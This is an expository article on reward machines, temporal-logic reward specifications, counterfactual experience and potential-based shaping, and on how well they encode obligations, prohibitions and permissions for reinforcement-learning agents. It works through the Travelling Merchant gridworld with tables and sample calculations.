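# Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications as sources of reinforcement-learning rewards, and how well they express norms

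## Norms, goals and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in most applications a programmer writes the function that computes it. One way to write that function is as a reward machine, a small automaton that issues rewards according to what has happened so far in the agent's run. Another is to use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time ("always", "eventually", "until"). Software can translate its formulas into similar automata.

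Most of this work has dealt with tasks, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office. A smaller line of research, much of it from TU Wien in Vienna, uses the same methods to teach agents rules of conduct, such as traffic rules, legal duties and moral prohibitions. Rules of conduct differ in kind from tasks, and it is not obvious that they can be expressed faithfully as numerical rewards. Seeing where this might fail requires knowing how an agent learns from reward.

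### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use, it is a tuple

⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩

where S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, r(s, a, s′) the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The last item, γ, is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the present state and action alone fix the probabilities of what comes next.

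A policy is the agent's way of acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s)

The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points ten steps away adds about 35 points to the current return. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and makes the agent favor earlier rewards over later ones, which matters for duties that fall due late.

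Q-learning is the usual way to find a good policy when the agent does not know the probabilities in p. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

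The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the new estimate minus the old one, where the new estimate is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the old entry is 0, the step yields a reward of 50, the best entry in the next state is 100, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The new estimate is 140, so the entry moves to 14. While learning, the agent usually picks the action with the highest entry but occasionally picks one at random, so that it keeps discovering alternatives.

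Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. It is also "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from steps that another policy produced. However, its table becomes unmanageable when there are many states. Neural networks can replace the table, but convergence is then no longer guaranteed. Research on norms has mostly used tables. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, and describe earlier approaches as typically tabular and therefore limited to modest state spaces.

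### What a reward without memory cannot express

The reward function r(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the same step receives the same reward regardless of how the agent reached s.

Suppose a merchant must follow the rule "bring the ore to the market after visiting the rock", and the state records only the merchant's square. Two runs end with the same step onto the market square, though only one passed the rock on the way. The rule rewards only that run, but s, a and s′ are identical for the final step of both, so the function has to reward both or neither.

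"If you borrowed it, return it" fails in the same way, even with a richer state. Two travellers leave town through the same gate, each carrying an axe. One bought her axe and the other borrowed his. Only the borrower breaks the norm by leaving, but nothing about the gate, the axe or the act of leaving distinguishes the two cases.

In the coffee task, set in the small office grid that Toro Icarte and colleagues use as their example, the agent earns 1 point for stepping into the office if it picked up coffee earlier and broke no decorations on the way. Such rewards are non-Markovian with respect to the environment, meaning they depend on the history and not only on the current step.

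The missing fact can be added to the state. With one bit for "has visited the rock" and another for "this axe is borrowed", the reward again depends only on the present state. Every method in this family does some version of this, but a designer doing it by hand has to work out, for each rule, which facts about the past matter, when to record them and when to erase them. A reward machine does this bookkeeping, because its current state is the memory. The agent then learns over pairs of an environment state and a machine state.

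This limitation affects even everyday norms. Whether walking out of a supermarket with a carton of milk is shopping or theft depends on whether the person paid for it. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little give this as one of their objections to methods that infer a reward function from well-behaved demonstrators. Such a method cannot teach an agent to respect norms that depend on history if it assumes a Markovian domain.

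### Propositions, labels and traces

Rules speak of things like "at the market" or "carrying ore", whereas a state in an MDP may be a pair of coordinates or a grid of pixels. Something has to connect the two. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false at a given step, such as at_market or has_ore. The labelling function, L, reports which atomic propositions are true at each step. If AP is the set of all of them, then in the simplest case

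L : S → 2^AP

where 2^AP is the collection of all subsets of AP. Each state receives one such subset as its label, and any proposition missing from the subset is false there.

A run of the agent thereby produces a trace, the sequence of its labels. A short one might be

⟨ {at_home}, {at_rock}, {has_ore}, {at_market, has_ore} ⟩

A trace can be finite, as here, or infinite if the run never stops. Automata and temporal formulas take only the trace as input, so any rule written as one of them treats two runs with the same trace identically, even if their underlying states differ.

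The labels therefore have to cover everything that a rule refers to, and norms often refer to actions. A merchant beside a tree is in the same state whether the next action is to fell it or to walk on. If labels describe only states, no formula can forbid the felling itself. For this reason, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, add the chosen action to the label at each step. They remark that temporal-logic methods usually consider only state labels. Toro Icarte's group can also label actions, because their labelling function takes the whole step (s, a, s′) as its input.

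Nearly all of this research assumes a correct labelling function. That assumption is harmless in a grid game, where the programmer knows what is on every square. Neufeld and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that it would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection in images, could supply the labels.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

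A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. "You ought to stop at a red light" is a legal one, and "you ought to help an injured person" a moral one. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treats legal, social and moral norms alike and gives each the same two parts: a trigger, which is the condition under which the norm applies, and a target, which is what it demands or allows. Either part can refer to a state of affairs or to an action. With β for the trigger and α for the target, the notation is:

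- O(α|β): when β holds, α is obligatory.
- F(α|β): when β holds, α is forbidden. This is shorthand for O(¬α|β), an obligation that α not be the case.
- P(α|β): when β holds, α is permitted.

The red-light rule becomes O(stop | red_light). A norm with a trigger is called a conditional norm. A norm that always applies, such as a ban on entering dangerous places, has a trigger that is true at every step. This trigger is usually left out, as in F(at_danger). A set of norms that apply together is called a normative system.

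For the simplest duties, in which time plays no part, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni's *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a state as violating the obligation O(α|β) if β is true there and α is false. A run violates the obligation if it contains at least one such state, and otherwise complies with it. So a driver who never meets a red light complies with the red-light rule, just as a driver who stops at every one does. This matters once somebody attaches a reward to compliance. Duties with deadlines need a longer definition, because a single step isn't enough to determine whether the agent has met them.

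Unlike obligations and prohibitions, permissions cannot be violated. A person who may park in a street and parks elsewhere has done nothing wrong. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, so α is weakly permitted when there is no obligation to avoid it. A strong permission is an explicit exception that overrides a prohibition, as when one sign bans all parking and a second exempts residents. The work on rewards deals almost entirely with strong permissions.

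Legal theorists and logicians also recognise constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". These norms define terms used in other norms, for instance by specifying whether handing goods to a robber counts as negotiating with him, but they require nothing by themselves.

### How a norm differs from a goal

A goal defines success. If the goal is to deliver the ore, a run succeeds if the agent delivers it and fails otherwise, so a reward on delivery captures more or less the whole goal. Giving partial credit or rewarding speed refines the same idea.

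A norm specifies what ought to happen, but the agent can violate it. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account for general readers by two of the Vienna researchers, explains that obligations and prohibitions describe ideal or acceptable behaviour, which actual behaviour may not match, and are not statements that can be true or false. For example, a locked gate physically keeps people out of a field, while a "no entry" sign forbids entry but leaves it possible. Someone who walks in violates the prohibition, but it still applies to them and to everybody else.

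A normative system therefore has to allow for breaches, and it often imposes further requirements after one. In the AIhub article's driving example, a car must always keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to open up more room ahead. This second duty, which applies only when the first has been breached, is what logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. It has no natural counterpart among goals, because nobody specifies a delivery task by ranking the ways of failing to deliver.

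Norms also differ in how they handle exceptions. A strong permission suspends a prohibition in certain circumstances, and the prohibition applies again when those circumstances pass. A formula that a run must satisfy from start to finish allows only the exceptions written into it beforehand.

Rewards are an awkward way to express norms, because an agent that maximises its return treats a forbidden act only as one that loses points. If an act earns 50 points and the penalty for it is 5, the best policy includes the act despite the penalty. Scheutz and Little object to reinforcement learning on broader grounds. They argue that agents trained this way never form normative principles, so they cannot reason with them, weigh them against one another or appeal to them when asked to justify a breach.

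This objection seems right for systems in which a norm exists only as a pattern in the reward. It has less force against reward machines and temporal logic, which keep the rule as a formula that people can read and let them check afterwards which formula a given run broke. But only the designer has the explicit rule. During training, the agent receives a number, perhaps with the automaton's current state. Whether the method can teach norms depends on how much of a norm's behaviour, including its exceptions, its fallback duties and its persistence after a breach, such a limited signal can convey.

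### The Travelling Merchant

The Vienna group uses a small game called the Travelling Merchant throughout its work. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni introduced it in 2022, adapting an older resource-gathering game, and later papers made minor changes. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, gives one of the fuller descriptions.

The map is a grid of squares representing a forest. The merchant starts at home on one side, and the market is on the other. Some squares contain trees, which yield wood, and some contain rocks, which yield ore. A few are dangerous because bandits attack the merchant there. One dangerous square is on the only way out of the home area, so every journey to the market passes through it. The merchant can avoid a second dangerous square further on, but the route through it passes more resources. The merchant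 may not step straight back onto a square after leaving it.

Besides moving, the merchant has three actions that matter here. Extract takes wood from a tree or ore from a rock on the current square. Fight ends a bandit attack. Unload empties the merchant's inventory, which counts as a sale at the market. During an attack, unloading in effect buys off the bandits and ends the attack. The merchant can also try to run away, but this always fails because the experimenters set the chance of failure to 1. In the 2022 version, extracting and picking up were separate actions, so a merchant could fell a tree and leave the wood on the ground. Later versions merge the two actions.

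The labels give the type of square (at_tree, at_rock, at_danger, at_market, at_home), whether an attack is under way (attack), whether the sun has set (sundown), and what the merchant carries (has_wood, has_ore). Because the state includes the inventory, it already records some of the past without an automaton.

The merchant's own reward function gives points only for each resource extracted and each item unloaded at the market, and it penalises unloading anywhere else. In a worked example, Neufeld and colleagues set the rewards at 50 points per extraction and 100 per item sold. Extracting from a tree earns as much as extracting from a rock, and the function has no term for sparing a tree or avoiding a fight.

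The norms come on top of this, and the experimenters chose them to pull against it:

- F(extract | at_tree) forbids taking wood, which costs the merchant both the extraction payment and the later sale.
- P(extract | at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood) is an exception to that ban. A merchant who carries no wood yet may take some.
- F(at_danger) forbids entering dangerous squares, although the map makes one such entry unavoidable for anyone who wants to reach the market.
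- O(unload | at_danger ∧ attack) requires a merchant under attack to give up the goods. Obeying it forfeits the sale and also incurs the penalty for unloading away from the market.

Another norm sets a deadline by obliging the merchant to reach the market before sundown. The game is tiny enough to learn with a Q-table, and this version is deterministic. Results can show whether a method handles a given kind of norm at all, but they are poor evidence of how it would perform in larger or less predictable settings.

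## How a reward machine issues rewards

A reward machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and each new label can move it to another. The reward depends on the machine's current state and the agent's latest step.

### The parts of the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set AP of atomic propositions as a tuple

⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

where U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts. F is a separate set of terminal states, which end the episode (one complete run of the agent). It can be empty if the task never ends. The transition function

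δᵤ : U × 2^AP → U ∪ F

takes the current machine state and the current label, and gives the next machine state. It has an entry for every possible label, so the machine never gets stuck.

The last item, δᵣ, produces the reward and comes in two versions. In a *simple* reward machine the output is a number:

δᵣ : U × 2^AP → ℝ

In the general version the output is a whole reward function:

δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ]

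In a general reward machine, the machine state selects one of several ordinary reward functions, and the selected function computes the reward from the details of the step. This helps when the reward depends on something the propositions leave out. A general machine could charge the merchant in proportion to the distance from the market, whereas a simple one can only attach different amounts to different labels. Every simple machine is a special case of the general kind, because a reward function can look up the label and return the corresponding number. A simple machine is enough for a norm stated entirely in propositions.

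Definitions differ slightly in how they assign rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) attaches a number to each pair of old and new machine states, while *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) attaches a reward function to each pair. Using a single number complicates prohibitions. If felling a tree and walking past it both lead from a given state to the same next state, they receive the same reward, so the designer has to add a state to penalise only the felling.

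### A machine for the merchant

Suppose the merchant should visit the rock, then the market, and never extract wood. A reward machine for this task has four states: start, rock visited, done and wood extracted. Only "done" is terminal. The machine supplies the entire reward, replacing the merchant's usual rewards for extraction and sales. The merchant gains 100 points for finishing and loses 40 for extracting wood, though both numbers are only illustrative.

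Four propositions matter: at_rock, at_market, at_tree and the action extract. In each state, the first row whose condition holds applies.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | extract ∧ at_tree | wood extracted | −40 |
| start | at_rock | rock visited | 0 |
| start | anything else | start | 0 |
| rock visited | extract ∧ at_tree | wood extracted | −40 |
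| rock visited | at_market | done | 100 |
| rock visited | anything else | rock visited | 0 |
| wood extracted | any label | wood extracted | 0 |

Four propositions allow 16 labels, so the full transition function has 48 entries, 16 for each of the three non-terminal states. Writing conditions instead of listing labels reduces the 48 entries to seven rows.

With the environment in state s and the machine in state u, one step goes like this:

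1. The agent chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to s′, with probability p(s′ | s, a).
3. The labelling function gives the label σ = L(s, a, s′).
4. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).
5. The agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ), which depends on the state that the machine has just left.

If u′ is terminal the episode ends, and otherwise the next step begins from s′ and u′.

Two short runs, which omit the bandits and the empty squares, show how the machine works. In the first, the merchant walks past a tree, reaches the rock, extracts ore and goes to the market. In the second, the merchant visits the rock, stops at a tree, extracts wood and goes to the market.

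| Step | First run: label | Machine state after | Reward | Second run: label | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {at_tree} | start | 0 | {at_rock} | rock visited | 0 |
| 2 | {at_rock} | rock visited | 0 | {at_tree} | rock visited | 0 |
| 3 | {extract, at_rock} | rock visited | 0 | {extract, at_tree} | wood extracted | −40 |
| 4 | {at_market} | done | 100 | {at_market} | wood extracted | 0 |

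Both runs end with the label {at_market}, but this last step earns 100 points in the first run and nothing in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 72.9 and −32.4. Each trace determines a single path through the machine, a property that *RM-VLM* (2026) states in its definition. Anyone with a log of the labels can therefore replay a run and find the step that incurred the penalty.

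### The product MDP

The merchant's rewards are non-Markovian with respect to the environment, but they become Markovian in the product MDP, which has pairs ⟨s, u⟩ as its states and keeps the original actions and discount factor. As long as u is not terminal, its transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

and, for a simple machine, its rewards are

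r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

All the randomness comes from the environment. Given s, a and s′, the labelling function determines the label, and the label and the machine's current state u determine the machine's next state and the reward. The current pair (s, u) and the action a therefore determine the probability of each next pair and the reward that goes with it, regardless of how the agent reached the current pair.

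Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected return in the product MDP as in the environment with the machine attached. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the pairs of environment and machine states, and it keeps any convergence guarantee it had. Q-learning needs only an extra index in its table, Q(s, u, a). An environment with 1,000 states and the merchant's three non-terminal machine states would need entries for 3,000 pairs. The extra index lets the merchant act differently on the same square, turning towards the rock in "start" and towards the market in "rock visited". The designer can also use the machine's structure to speed up learning.

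This works only if the agent can see both parts of the pair. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) consider agents that receive partial observations instead of the full environment state, so the labels must also come from observations. A reward machine is "perfect" for such an environment if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. A machine can issue the right rewards without meeting this condition. Suppose the merchant passes a signpost warning of a blocked road further on. The four-state machine would still issue the right rewards, but it doesn't record the warning, so the merchant would lack a fact needed to choose a route.

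### From rewards on histories to reward machines

The idea of enlarging the state until the reward becomes Markovian predates reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered planning problems in which rewards depend on history. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. They wrote each behaviour to be rewarded as a formula in a temporal logic whose operators refer to the past, because they held that a reward should depend on what has already happened. Each formula has a number, and the reward at any step is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true of the history up to that step.

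They also showed that such a formula can easily reward the wrong thing. If the formula is just G, meaning that the goal holds now, the agent earns the reward at every step it spends at the goal, so it gains by staying there. To reward only the first arrival, the formula must also require that G has never held before. In the merchant's machine, the terminal state "done" has the same effect.

Their algorithm turns such a problem into an ordinary MDP by attaching to each environment state a formula that summarises the relevant past. Suppose the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only propositions and every state can follow every other, the four original states become twelve. When the reward depends on whether P was true n steps ago, the agent must remember the last n values of P, so there are 2^n possible summaries.

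Later work specified rewards in other languages. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011, first appeared in 2006) used a forward-looking logic with a special symbol for when the reward is due. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) used a logic that describes finite traces.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in a 2018 conference paper, and the definition given above comes from the 2022 journal version. Their automaton is separate from the environment, so a designer can reuse it on a different map. The 1996 algorithm needs the environment's possible transitions in advance because it goes through them to build its summaries. A reward machine needs only the labels, which suits an agent that hasn't yet learned how its environment behaves.

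*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed the reward machine as a common format for rewards, into which software could translate formulas from several languages. The paper describes it as a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output on every transition, whereas an ordinary finite automaton only accepts or rejects its input.

### Task and prohibition in one table

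In the merchant's table, the task is a row with a reward of 100, and the prohibition is two rows with a reward of −40. All three rows have the same form: a machine state, a condition, a next state and a number. The state name "wood extracted" is for human readers, and changing it to "u₃" would change neither the rewards nor the best policy.

The literature on tasks also treats prohibitions and instructions alike. Camacho and colleagues list "Always avoid zombies" alongside an instruction to build a bridge as behaviours worth rewarding, and assign each a numerical reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine for a coffee task, breaking a decoration leads to a terminal state with no reward. This is reasonable for a task, since the agent has failed and can start again.

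A norm such as "never extract wood" doesn't specify what happens after a breach, so the designer has to decide. With the table above, a merchant who has felled one tree can fell all the others without further penalty, even though the prohibition still applies. One remedy is to deduct 40 points for each later extraction too. Another is to delete the fourth state and deduct 40 points for each extraction while the machine stays in its current state. The second run would then collect the 100 points at the market, and its return would rise from −32.4 to 40.5. Both remedies penalise every breach, but only the latter lets a merchant who has broken the rule still gain from finishing the task.

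The version without the fourth state could also represent an arrangement with no prohibition. Suppose the owner of the forest lets anybody extract wood for a fee of 40 points. A merchant who pays the fee has done nothing wrong, yet the machine for this arrangement is identical to the one that fines an offender. The agent receives the same rewards in the same circumstances, so it cannot learn from its training whether the 40 points are a fine or a fee.

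Some definitions, such as those in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* and *RM-VLM*, give the machine one accepting state, which marks success at a task, and one rejecting state, which marks failure. A merchant who breaks a prohibition could therefore end up in the same rejecting state as one who merely drops the ore in a river. In *RM-VLM* the episode also ends in that state, so the agent can't do anything it ought to do after a breach.

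### What a finite machine cannot recognise

A machine with finitely many states has finite memory, so it can recognise exactly those patterns that a regular expression can describe using sequence, choice and repetition. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that this limits which rewards a reward machine can express. One state is enough for any Markovian reward function. A reward can also depend on history if it only distinguishes histories by a finite set of regular expressions. It cannot depend on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a state.

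"Return as many as you took" fails for this reason. Suppose a machine has k states, and consider k + 1 runs in which the merchant borrows 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k axes. There are more runs than states, so two runs must leave the machine in the same state. Say the merchant borrowed i axes in the first of these and j > i in the second. If the merchant now returns i axes, the machine gives the same rewards in both runs, although the merchant has settled the debt in the first and still owes j − i axes in the second.

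The difficulty disappears if nobody may borrow more than three axes at a time, because four machine states can then track how many are owed. The designer could also have the labelling function output a proposition such as nothing_owed, but then that function has to count the axes owed.

A reward machine issues a reward at each step based on a finite history, while linear temporal logic (LTL) can also state conditions on an infinite run as a whole, such as returning to the market infinitely often. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks reward machines below LTL in expressive power. Most everyday duties have a deadline or at least some practical limit, so for them the size of the machine is likely to be a bigger problem.

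### Larger machines

A reward machine's size becomes a problem when an agent can complete several subtasks in any order. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, point out that an ordinary machine needs a state for each subset of completed subtasks, or 2^N states for N subtasks. For example, a duty to return ten different things to their owners in any order would need 1,024 states.

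Their *numeric* reward machine shortens such rules by using a counter, for example of the boxes still to be collected. The counter must have fixed bounds and can only go down. Software converts the machine into an ordinary one before learning starts, so the notation can't express any pattern that an ordinary machine can't. Two other versions reduce how much the agent has to learn. An *agenda* machine merges states with the same remaining subtasks and the same stage of progress, and a *coupled* machine splits states by subtask so that the agent can learn each subtask separately. In Levina and colleagues' experiments, learning with coupled machines scaled better than the baseline methods in four test domains.

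Recognizing patterns that aren't regular requires unbounded memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds this memory as a stack, a store in which only the top item is accessible. In the paper's maze example, the agent has to find a treasure and leave by retracing its path. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in, then removes a move each time the agent makes the opposite one on the way out. A stack can also handle the rule "return as many as you took" if the machine adds a token for each axe borrowed and removes one for each axe returned.

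The stack makes the product MDP much larger, because each state includes the stack's contents. With four directions and up to ten stored moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that see only the top k symbols. In the maze, the best policy needs only the top symbol, which indicates the next move back. In the borrowing case, the top symbol would show only that the merchant still owes something, and a merchant deciding whether a long trip is worthwhile might need to know how much.

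A single stack also cannot keep two independent counts, which the machine needs if the merchant borrows axes and carts and may return them in any order. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine for this purpose. With two or more counters, the machine can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, but the agent has more to learn with every combination of counter values it might reach.

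An ordinary reward machine attaches a fixed number to each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises this to noisy rewards. *FORM* (2025) replaces atomic propositions with first-order logic, which has variables and quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in a first-order temporal logic. In propositional form, "if you borrowed it, return it" needs separate propositions for the axe, the cart and every other object. A first-order rule can cover them all, which brings it closer to how people state norms.

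## Counterfactual experience and reward shaping from the machine's structure

Each state in a reward machine adds another full set of state-action pairs for the agent to learn about. Ordinary Q-learning over the product MDP updates one Q-value per step, so it learns about a machine state only while the machine is in it. A merchant who reaches the market square before visiting the rock learns only that the market gives no reward before that visit.

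Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that hiding the reward machine from the agent wastes information. The agent doesn't know how the environment behaves, but a programmer wrote the reward machine, so there is little reason to keep it from the agent. A learning algorithm that can read the machine can work out what the same step would have earned in any other machine state. It can also use the machine's structure to reward progress before the task is complete, or to split the task into parts.

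### Counterfactual experience

The method for reusing steps is *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM. The agent takes a real step from s to s′ by action a, and the labelling function gives the label σ. For every non-terminal machine state ū, the algorithm looks up the reward and the next state that the machine would have produced from there, and builds the tuple

⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, σ), s′, δᵤ(ū, σ)⟩

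One of these tuples is what really happened, and the rest are counterfactual. The algorithm then applies the usual Q-learning update to each of them, with ū′ standing for δᵤ(ū, σ):

Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + η [ δᵣ(ū, σ) + γ · max Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a) ]

The update omits the maximum term if the episode would end there. The agent then continues from the actual environment and machine states. In code, CRM adds two lines to tabular Q-learning.

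This example uses the merchant's four-state machine, with every table entry at 0, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. The merchant, who hasn't yet visited the rock, steps onto the market from the square beside it, which gives the label {at_market}.

| Machine state ū | Next machine state | Reward | New entry for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| start (the real one) | start | 0 | 0 |
| rock visited | done | 100 | 50 |
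| wood extracted | wood extracted | 0 | 0 |

The merchant received no reward, but the table now has an entry of 50 for stepping onto the market after visiting the rock. If the merchant later steps onto the square beside the market from one further away, the same update gives that step an entry of 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 22.5 in "rock visited". These updates build up a route to the market in the table before the merchant has ever found the rock.

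CRM needs an off-policy learner because the merchant chose this step while the machine was in "start", and might have chosen differently in "rock visited". Q-learning can still use the extra tuples because its update assumes the best next action, whichever policy chose the current one. Proximal policy optimization, one of the two neural-network methods that Neufeld and colleagues use in their 2026 paper, learns from the current policy's own actions, so it can't use the extra tuples directly.

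The same group's earlier algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. QRM and CRM make identical updates when Q-values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, whereas CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

### When the extra experience is valid

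Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with a Q-table converges to an optimal policy under the same condition as ordinary Q-learning. The proof reuses the standard one and needs only one additional fact:

p(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a)

Here u′ is the machine state that follows from u and the label. The environment's next state depends on s and a, not on the machine's state. A step the merchant took while the machine was in "start" is therefore just as good a sample of what would have happened in "rock visited".

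The paper deals with tasks, but this condition also matters for norms, because people often respond to breaches. Suppose the owner of the forest closes the road to anyone who has felled a tree, and the environment state doesn't record the closure. Ordinary Q-learning over pairs of environment and machine states can still cope, since the machine state "wood extracted" indicates that the road is closed. CRM goes wrong because, when a merchant who has felled no tree walks down the road, it also generates a tuple in which an offender gets through. The designer can fix this by adding the closure to the environment state.

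CRM also depends more on correct labels than ordinary Q-learning does, because a wrong label can spoil an update for every machine state rather than a single update.

### Learning the cost of a breach without committing it

For some norms, CRM lets an agent learn the penalty for a violation from a step in which it violated no norm. This follows from how the method works, although the paper that introduced CRM doesn't discuss it.

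A reward machine can encode the rule "if you borrowed it, return it" with two states, "nothing borrowed" and "axe borrowed", and deduct 40 points if the traveller leaves town while in the "axe borrowed" state. A traveller who owns her axe loses nothing when she leaves through the gate. From that one step, CRM also generates the tuple for "axe borrowed", with its reward of −40. If she borrows an axe in a later episode, the table already contains a penalty for taking it through that gate.

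"Never extract wood" is different because the breach is visible in the label. The merchant's machine deducts 40 points only for a label that contains both extract and at_tree, and no such label appears until the merchant fells a tree. The merchant therefore has to commit the breach once before CRM can apply the penalty to other machine states, so that a breach in "start" also corrects the entry for "rock visited". If breaches during training do real harm, CRM reduces the harm only for norms whose violation depends on the past.

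Even then, it covers only what the agent has tried. A traveller who has always used the north gate has learned nothing about leaving by the south gate with a borrowed axe. Unlike a table, a neural network might generalise from one gate to the other.

### Potentials from the machine

Unlike CRM, reward shaping changes the rewards. It adds small rewards along the way so that the agent can start learning before it happens to complete the whole task. The risk is that the agent will collect these rewards instead of doing the task.

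Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 a form of payment that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same, but the designer still has to choose a potential that helps. Camacho and colleagues showed how to compute one automatically from a reward machine.

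They treat the machine as a small decision process of its own, in which the labels are the actions and the agent may pick any label it likes. Value iteration then finds the best return obtainable from each machine state. It starts with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeats

v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes. This ignores the map entirely, as though the rock and the market were always one step away. It also works only for simple reward machines, since the rewards of a general machine depend on details of the environment.

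For the merchant's machine with γ = 0.9, the best label in "rock visited" is at_market, so that state has value 100. The best label in "start" is at_rock, which gives no immediate reward but leads to "rock visited", so "start" has value 0.9 × 100 = 90. "Done" and "wood extracted" have value 0 because no further reward is possible from either. The paper then sets the potential to the *negative* of the value, Φ(u) = −v(u), which gives −90 for "start", −100 for "rock visited" and 0 for the other two.

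| Transition | Original reward | γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → start | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| start → rock visited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| start → wood extracted | −40 | 90 | 50 |
| rock visited → rock visited | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| rock visited → done | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| rock visited → wood extracted | −40 | 100 | 60 |
| wood extracted → wood extracted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merchant now earns 9 points per step before visiting the rock and 10 after, and the reward for finishing doubles. Strangely, felling a tree now earns 50 or 60 points instead of losing 40. The same thing happens in the published coffee task, where the shaped machine gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration.

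### Why the best policy survives

The odd figures do no harm in the long run because the added payments cancel. Over a run of T steps they sum to

Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(uₜ₊₁) − Φ(uₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, or goes on forever so that γᵀ shrinks to 0, only −Φ(u₀) remains. This adds 90 points to the merchant's return, whatever the merchant does. Shaping raises the returns of the two runs in the previous section from 72.9 and −32.4 to 162.9 and 57.6, so the gap between them stays the same. The same argument works from any later pair, so shaping never changes the ranking of actions.

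This also explains why all terminal states, including the bad ones, need a potential of 0. If failure had a different potential from success, the remainder γᵀΦ(u_T) would depend on how the run ended, and the best policy might change. For the same reason, the designer has to count the last potential as 0 when the environment ends the episode, for instance at nightfall, while the machine is still in a non-terminal state.

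Shaping therefore can't make a weak penalty deter an offence. Suppose a designer adds the penalty of 40 points to the merchant's own rewards of 50 for extracting a piece of wood and 100 for selling it. Ignoring discounting and detours, a merchant who fells the tree gains 110 points overall. Potential-based shaping raises the return of the honest merchant and of the offender by the same amount, so felling remains the best policy, and shaping can at most help the merchant learn it sooner.

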